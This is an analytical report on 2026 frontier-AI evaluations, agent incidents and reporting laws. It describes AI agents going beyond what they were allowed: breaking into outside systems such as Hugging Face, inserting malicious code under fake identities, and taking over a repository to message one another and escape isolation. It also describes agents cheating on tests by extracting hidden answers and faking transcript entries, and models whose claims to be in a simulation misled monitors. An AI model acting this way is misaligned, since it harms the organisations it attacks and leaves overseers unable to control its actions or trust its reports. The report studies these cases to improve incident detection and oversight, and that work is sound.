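Later in July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skill. AI agents running on seven models had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, so these were near misses.

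Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. With so few events, the true rate under the same conditions could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95 per cent interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 10/122 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

The average does not show the large differences between models. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine runs must have used Mythos 5.

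| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

Mythos 5 accounted for more than a third of the runs. If AISI had run each of the seven models equally often, and each had kept its rate in the table, the overall rate would have been about 3.4 per cent. A change in the mix of models could therefore more than halve the overall rate without any model behaving better.

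The intervals are also too narrow, because the formula treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the data contain less information than ten separate events would.

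These figures do not measure the share of runs in ordinary use that would involve such actions. AISI had switched off the classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full ability. Cyber evaluations usually run without the released product's safeguards, as Anthropic notes in its account of other tests, in which its models breached real organisations. AISI had also given the agents open internet access. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

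Estimating a deployment rate from the test requires at least two numbers that the test does not provide: the share of ordinary runs that involve a comparable hacking task, and the share of unsanctioned actions that the classifiers would stop. Suppose that agents never behave this way on other tasks. If 1 in 1,000 runs involved such a task and the classifiers stopped 90 per cent of the unsanctioned actions, the deployment rate would be 0.082 × 0.001 × 0.1, or about 8 per million runs. If 1 in 20 runs involved such a task and the classifiers stopped only half of the actions, the rate would be about 2,050 per million, or 250 times as high.

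The test also could not show whether the classifiers work, because they were off in the runs at issue. Repeating the same tasks with the classifiers on would give a direct estimate of how much they help. The tests would have to run on a closed network, with a simulated internet for the agents to attack.

AISI has since promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run and better checks that tasks are solvable. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that later results will not be directly comparable with earlier ones. If next year's test produces unsanctioned actions in 2 per cent of runs, AISI will not know how much of the fall came from safer models unless it also runs Mythos 5 under the new conditions.

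### When the marking changes the result

Even an agreed count can produce very different scores. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

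| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Counting it as a success treats a trick that works in a test as if it were engineering skill. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

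This would make a rule with a numerical threshold hard to apply. If a law covered models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method and covered under either alternative. METR instead judged the model's danger from the long-term trend in AI and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This approach seems reasonable, but the company being evaluated supplied part of the evidence.

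Faulty test questions are another source of error. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By July, OpenAI had also audited the new benchmark and withdrawn its recommendation.

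In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4 per cent), while teams of five software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken overall.

The faults could raise or lower scores. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes. If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, only about 512 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72 per cent, if it passed every broken task, to 100 per cent.

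Much of the improvement would remain after this correction. The earlier score of 23.3 per cent equals about 170 passes, which is at most 33 per cent of the sound tasks, so the rate on sound tasks rose by at least 39 percentage points. Cheating is harder to rule out. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

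OpenAI uses such results in decisions about deployment and safety, so a bad benchmark can affect which safeguards a model gets. The audit also shows that anyone with access to an evaluation's questions can check them years later. Incident data lacks this advantage, because nobody can go back and detect a medical error that a hospital failed to notice.

Some choices of method involve trade-offs. In its cyber tests, AISI limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task. This keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the best models can do. In later work, AISI found that raising the limit changes both measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. A fixed limit is probably better for tracking trends, and a generous one for estimating the worst that an attacker could achieve.

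### A trial with a control group

Most evaluations test the model alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes people more capable, and included a control group without AI.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates in the Boston area. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks. The only instruction they received was safety training and a general lesson on using AI. Three of the tasks, cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, formed a core sequence that models how someone might make a virus from its genetic code. Staff assessed the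 results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from AI cutting success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

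The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a standard two-sided test.

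The results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and got further through the steps of most tasks. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

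Results depend heavily on which outcome a study measures. In a separate study in AISI's report, people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a good protocol is easier than carrying one out. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to handle cells.

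AISI also found that novices who used a model more were more likely to succeed at laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture. Heavier users may be more determined, which is a good reason to rely on random assignment rather than comparing participants by how much they used the model.

Participants in the trial began with models such as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models. A government that cited the trial today as proof that AI offers little help with biology would be relying on results from models more than a year out of date. The frontier companies' industry association also helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

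The trial ran the models without their safety classifiers, so it measured capability. But if those models gave novices no real help with the full sequence, blocking their answers could have prevented little harm of this kind, however well the safeguards worked. A third group using the same models with the classifiers on would have measured the protection directly. If, for example, 20 per cent of people succeeded with an unprotected model, 8 per cent with a protected one and 7 per cent with no model, the safeguards would have removed almost all of the increase.

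### Missing human baselines

Without the internet group, the 5.2 per cent success rate might have looked like evidence that AI had given four novices a dangerous skill. Many evaluations have no such comparison. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies' reports on new models often omit a human comparison even when it is highly relevant. Other reports claim that a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

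The meaning of an evaluation result can depend on the expertise of the people the model is compared with. AISI used people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent on its biology questions. The best models scored up to 60 per cent higher in relative terms, or about 61 per cent. This comparison is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to consult a model, but a novice with a search engine is a more relevant baseline for judging the risk of misuse.

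Experts' guesses are a poor substitute for a measured baseline. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear. The researchers, however, underestimated how well novices without AI would do at cell culture by a wide margin.

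Tendency tests need human baselines too. An 8.2 per cent rate of unsanctioned actions would be alarming if professional security testers almost never did the same. AISI could check by giving human testers the same networks, faulty prompts and vague instructions about the internet. Some of them might also attack systems they should have left alone, though probably few would invent identities to deceive a stranger.

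### Self-graded and unpublished results

Companies run many of the evaluations of their own models and decide what the results mean. In the GPT-5.6 system card, for example, OpenAI concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. As with Waymo's mileage, the company that holds the data benefits from a good result, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests. Public corrections help. OpenAI's change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card shows that in September 2026 the company revised the model's results on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test.

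Outside testers are not fully independent either. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions as a result. It still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

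Published results may also be unrepresentative. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models but had previously shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI has good reason to limit what it publishes, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers. But the public cannot tell whether the two models in the 40-fold comparison were typical of the rest.

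Selective reporting can be subtler than withholding a whole test. If a company tries five attack methods on a safeguard and publishes only the four that failed, the safeguard will appear to have stopped every attack. McCaslin and colleagues describe another form, in which a company reports results only for a model with its safeguards on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak. AISI did the opposite in July, testing only with the safeguards off. Readers need both results to see how much the safeguards achieve and what happens if they fail.

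### Standards for reporting evaluations

Researchers have been asking for better disclosure for several years. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommended that frontier developers share worrying results with other developers, outside parties or regulators. It also proposed that, before deployment, they share risk assessments and their reasons for thinking a release safe.

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard turns this general aim into a checklist for tests of chemical and biological capability. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report should state the exact model version tested, which safeguards were active, how many times the test was run and how uncertain the result is. It should describe the human baseline, or explain why there is none and offer another comparison. Where possible, the developer should say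 in advance what result would change its conclusion. It should also mention any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

Some of these details could help someone build a weapon. STREAM allows a company to leave such details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishes a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the body can speak freely.

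STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could complete every item for a benchmark in which 30 per cent of the questions were broken. The checklist would still help outsiders find the problem, because it calls for a sample question and a description of how the developer checked the marking. STREAM applies only to benchmarks for now, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

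A reporting standard cannot reveal evaluations that nobody reports. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences address this partly through preregistration, recording their plans before they have results. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before the participants began work, which made it hard to drop a disappointing result unnoticed. Developers and government institutes could do the same for safeguard tests, with a confidential register for sensitive ones. Outsiders could then at least count the tests that had taken place and those that had never led to a published result.

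## The 2026 AI agent incidents: who found out, and when

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google confirmed in 2026 that their AI agents had accessed other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. Where the dates are known, the companies told those affected within nine days of finding an incident, but finding it could take months. These dates are one measure of how well companies detect and disclose failures, but they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found.

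### Dates and delays

The first incident to become public was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It announced the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Dates in the table are in 2026 unless it gives another year.

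| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Authorities told | Made public | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its agents |
| OpenAI agents access an Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
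| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic model breaks into other outside systems | January | August | Unknown | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google incident involving three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September | Unknown |
| Anthropic model submits 20 US visa forms | One in May, 19 in August 2025 or 2026 | Unknown | 8 October | By 10 October | Apparently Anthropic |
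| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

These events differ greatly in severity. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the murder tip came from a model that Anthropic had asked to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The State Department processed none of the visa forms.

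The next table splits each delay into the time a developer took to find the incident and the time it then took to tell those affected. A delay is shown as a range when only the month of an event is known.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 9 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | 72–101 days |
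| Anthropic, earliest of the three organisations | 85–114 days | 3 days | 88–117 days |
| Anthropic, January incident | 182–242 days | At most 39 days | 182–251 days |
| Anthropic, visa form in May | Unknown | Unknown | 130–160 days |
| Anthropic, murder tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

Philadelphia's police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Almost nine-tenths of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so better monitoring might have saved more than two months, while a stricter deadline for notifying the police could have saved at most nine days.

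In the Medicare case, the time OpenAI took to find the access cannot be separated from the time it took to report it. OpenAI might have found the access in June and waited, or found it on 9 September and told the Australian government the next day. The same uncertainty applies to Google's confirmation, which came three to five months after the event.

Accounts differ on the year the visa forms arrived. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official as saying that 19 of the forms arrived in August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which relies on other press reports, puts them in August 2026. The first date is better sourced. If it is right, more than 13 months passed before Anthropic told the department, compared with 38 to 68 days if the second is right.

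### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Its technical report traces the problem to an internal software repository, where agents first wrote a file of their own on 20 April. In May, agents in training runs began using the repository to leave messages for one another. On 26 May they used it to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time.

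On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The repository crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about, and allowed evaluations to resume on 7 July, but agents had regained internet access by 8 July.

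Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. Part of the problem was internal communication. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or that the agents' messages mattered.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found its connection to the attack through a separate alert on 19 July about agents attacking its internal systems. Its investigators discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an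 OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made this connection. Measured from that day, its notification time looks excellent, but the figure depends on when one considers OpenAI to have known.

| Starting point | What OpenAI's staff had seen | Days until OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | Agents messaging one another and using the internet without permission | About 55 |
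| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | 23 |
| 5 July | Agents in control of the repository | 15 |
| 19 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems | 1 |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | 0 |

The first three starting points come before the July breach, so intervals counted from them can't fairly be called delays in reporting it. They do measure how long OpenAI took to recognise a serious failure of containment. Events in May also warranted a report to Hugging Face, because agents used its customers' exposed login tokens to create material on its site. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack.

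OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so a new rule on responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An auditor could check whether staff follow the rule by counting how many such alerts led to a pause.

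### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

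The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal a benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, all as small tests of the method.

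The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. At first they had only about 285, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set covering agents that had interacted with the message board.

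To check how complete this larger set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the data captured a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there. Other investigators could use the same method to estimate recording rates wherever two sets of logs should match.

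The investigation could not check OpenAI's account of the warnings, so the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong come only from OpenAI. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation were also out of scope.

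The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge that, while drafting and editing, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their findings, but this shows a weakness of investigations that depend on an invitation.

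The researchers could not run the internal prototype that made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved. They could not explain why many agents stopped early on 12 July, or rule out that agents had altered some records. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

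PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* cites a 9 September report that independent investigators had found the agents communicating through more than 10 previously undisclosed websites.

### How one disclosure set off other searches

On 21 July, OpenAI named its agents as the attackers. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It searched 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet, and by 24 July had found six in which they broke into a total of three organisations. Anthropic could initially contact only two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

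While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. In response, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and a model reviewed those. Anthropic says the scan found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but it is little evidence about how many the scan would miss. A method that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would find four out of four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, so they were not a blind test.

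Anthropic then looked for less serious cases, and most of the incidents it disclosed in October came from this review. Its report on 9 October included the murder tip and a form that a model had submitted to a real government website after failing to use a practice version. In September, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Anderson.

The incidents were disclosed in quick succession starting in July, but they happened between January and July, except for the larger batch of visa forms, which came either before or after that period. The burst of disclosures is therefore poor evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous in the summer. Some of the increase could still be real, because companies were giving more capable models more demanding tasks. To find out how much, an analyst would need to search each month's logs in the same way and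 know how many runs each month had.

Anthropic has more entries in the table than any other developer, but it has also described its searches in detail. Regulators comparing companies should therefore ask each one which logs it searched, which months the search covered and what method it used, even if it found nothing.

### What the records lacked

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how often its agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but give no exact number. The 700 attackers would be 3.5 per cent of 20,000 agents, but only 0.8 per cent of 90,000. Outsiders would also need the total for each model to tell whether the prototype was more likely to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether OpenAI had run it more often.

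Anthropic's published totals give two very different rates. The six runs it found in July were about 43 per million of the runs it searched then. The seven runs behind all four break-ins were about 0.015 per million of the 481 million transcripts it searched later. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mostly because Anthropic added other kinds of transcript, including many in which no model had a hacking task. The first rate is closer to break-ins per opportunity, although the July search left out some runs with internet access.

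Identifying whose agent was responsible was a separate problem. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model was behind them. Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days and had no reason to connect it with Anthropic. If each agent's outside connections carried an identifier that the agent could not remove, a victim could contact the developer immediately.

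Many research workloads at OpenAI shared a login for the software repository, so even OpenAI might not be able to tell which agent had made an entry under that login. The transcripts given to the outside researchers had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

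The agents also had access to the logs of their own activity. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to make editing it relatively feasible. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletion and consider material changes unlikely. A second copy that agents can't access would let investigators check for changes.

### Indicators from the dates

The share of incidents that developers find themselves is the easiest indicator to calculate. If Anthropic's three organisations are counted separately, seven incidents have an identifiable finder, and the developer apparently found six of them first (86 per cent). All six were Anthropic's. At least four were found by searching old transcripts, so the 86 per cent is weak evidence of whether companies notice failures as they happen. Developers should report live detections and later discoveries separately.

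A better search can make time to detection look worse. After July, the longest delay among Anthropic's known break-ins was at most 114 days. Finding the January incident raised this to at least 182 days. One remedy is to group incidents by the month in which they happened and revise each month's figure as more are found. Suppose a company knows of six incidents from January and found all of them within 30 days. It would report a 30-day detection rate of 100 per cent for January. If it found another four in August, it would lower that rate to 60 per cent, which would measure its monitoring in January more accurately.

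Time to notification needs a fixed starting point. A sensible one is the date of the first alert that a later review links to the incident, reported alongside the date staff understood what had happened. For the July attack on Hugging Face, the first date would be 27 June or 5 July, depending on which alerts the reviewer linked to the incident, and the second would be 20 July. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately, PJ Media reports, but did not specify penalties for failing to do so.

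Pressure to disclose quickly will produce some mistakes. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. In September it said it had relied too much on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also disclosed that one model had deleted records, which its July account had not mentioned. OpenAI revised its account too. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure only when a company makes them silently. If regulators treated every dated correction as a fault, companies would have a reason to delay disclosure.

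The share of incidents independently investigated depends on whether agreed investigations count. Outsiders had completed an investigation for Hugging Face, and METR had signed an agreement to examine Anthropic's four break-ins. If nobody outside Anthropic is examining the visa forms or the murder tip, the share is one of seven incidents (14 per cent), or five of seven (71 per cent) counting those METR agreed to examine.

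These investigations also differ too much to count equally. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. An indicator should therefore record who chose the period, what data the investigators received and whether the company could remove material. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's work.

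All four indicators leave out undiscovered incidents, but tests can give some idea of how many a company would miss. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the transcripts of its first three break-ins. The monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, missed one of the three because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm.

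Anthropic already knew those transcripts, so an outside tester should use new ones. The tester could stage 50 harmless break-ins on a closed network, without warning the staff who watch for them, and record how many the staff found and how quickly. If the staff found 30, their detection rate for that kind of break-in would be 60 per cent.

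## Frontier AI reporting laws: what must be reported and what will be published

Most of the 2026 agent incidents became public because a company chose to disclose them or outsiders found them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its incident only when a newspaper asked for comment. Reporting laws could require disclosure, but California says the attack on Hugging Face fell outside its law, and experts disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covered it. California's first official summary, due from January 2027, could therefore omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI safety incident of 2026.

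### What each law requires

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
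- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm, so SB 53 covers one narrow type of near miss.

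New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta say both laws use essentially the same definition as California's but shorten the deadline.

The EU's duty applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Companies can sign an accompanying Code of Practice to show how they will comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. The Code's deadlines in the table come from TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

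| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | One of the four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
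| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Near misses | Only certain deception by a model | Essentially the same | Not in the Act; companies that sign the Code must take them into account |

*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds three places where the Code mentions near misses. For example, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. The Code therefore expects companies to learn from near misses, but it does not make each one a reportable incident.

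According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, large developers must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These assessments give officials some information about unreleased models, but a company could judge the risk to be low without listing the times its agents escaped from a test.

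Which incidents the laws cover matters more than the difference in their deadlines. Anthropic took nine days to tell Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's if either law had covered the tip. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month after discovering that the Australian Medicare portal had been accessed, then emailed a general public inbox. That would have missed both deadlines, but they say no agent breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' shared definition of a reportable incident.

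### What the public will see

Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by CounselStack, California's public-records law does not cover individual incident reports, assessments of internal use or reports from employees. Before officials share a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office might publish little more than totals, because even an anonymised entry about agents breaking into a platform for sharing AI models would identify Hugging Face and OpenAI.

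Totals could still be useful if the office chose them well. It could publish how many reports came from developers and how many from the public, who may also submit them. It could add how many met the legal definition and how long developers took to report. Reports that fell short of the definition would be especially useful to count, because a large number would suggest that the law excludes many events people consider serious.

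Outsiders know even less about reports to the EU. In early September, a journalist asked the Commission about a dormant German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over to exchange messages. According to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that "in this case" the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. TNW and Hennis took this to mean a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

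Regnier may have been referring to OpenAI's earlier report on Hugging Face. The Commission also refused to say when it received the report he mentioned, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had filed it "without undue delay".

### Did the law cover the Hugging Face attack?

Californian officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published account suggests damage close to $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident comes closest, because the agents got around OpenAI's attempts to isolate them and some faked entries in their transcripts. This would count only if the agents were deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and an earlier, broader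 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, thinks the narrower approach was a mistake.

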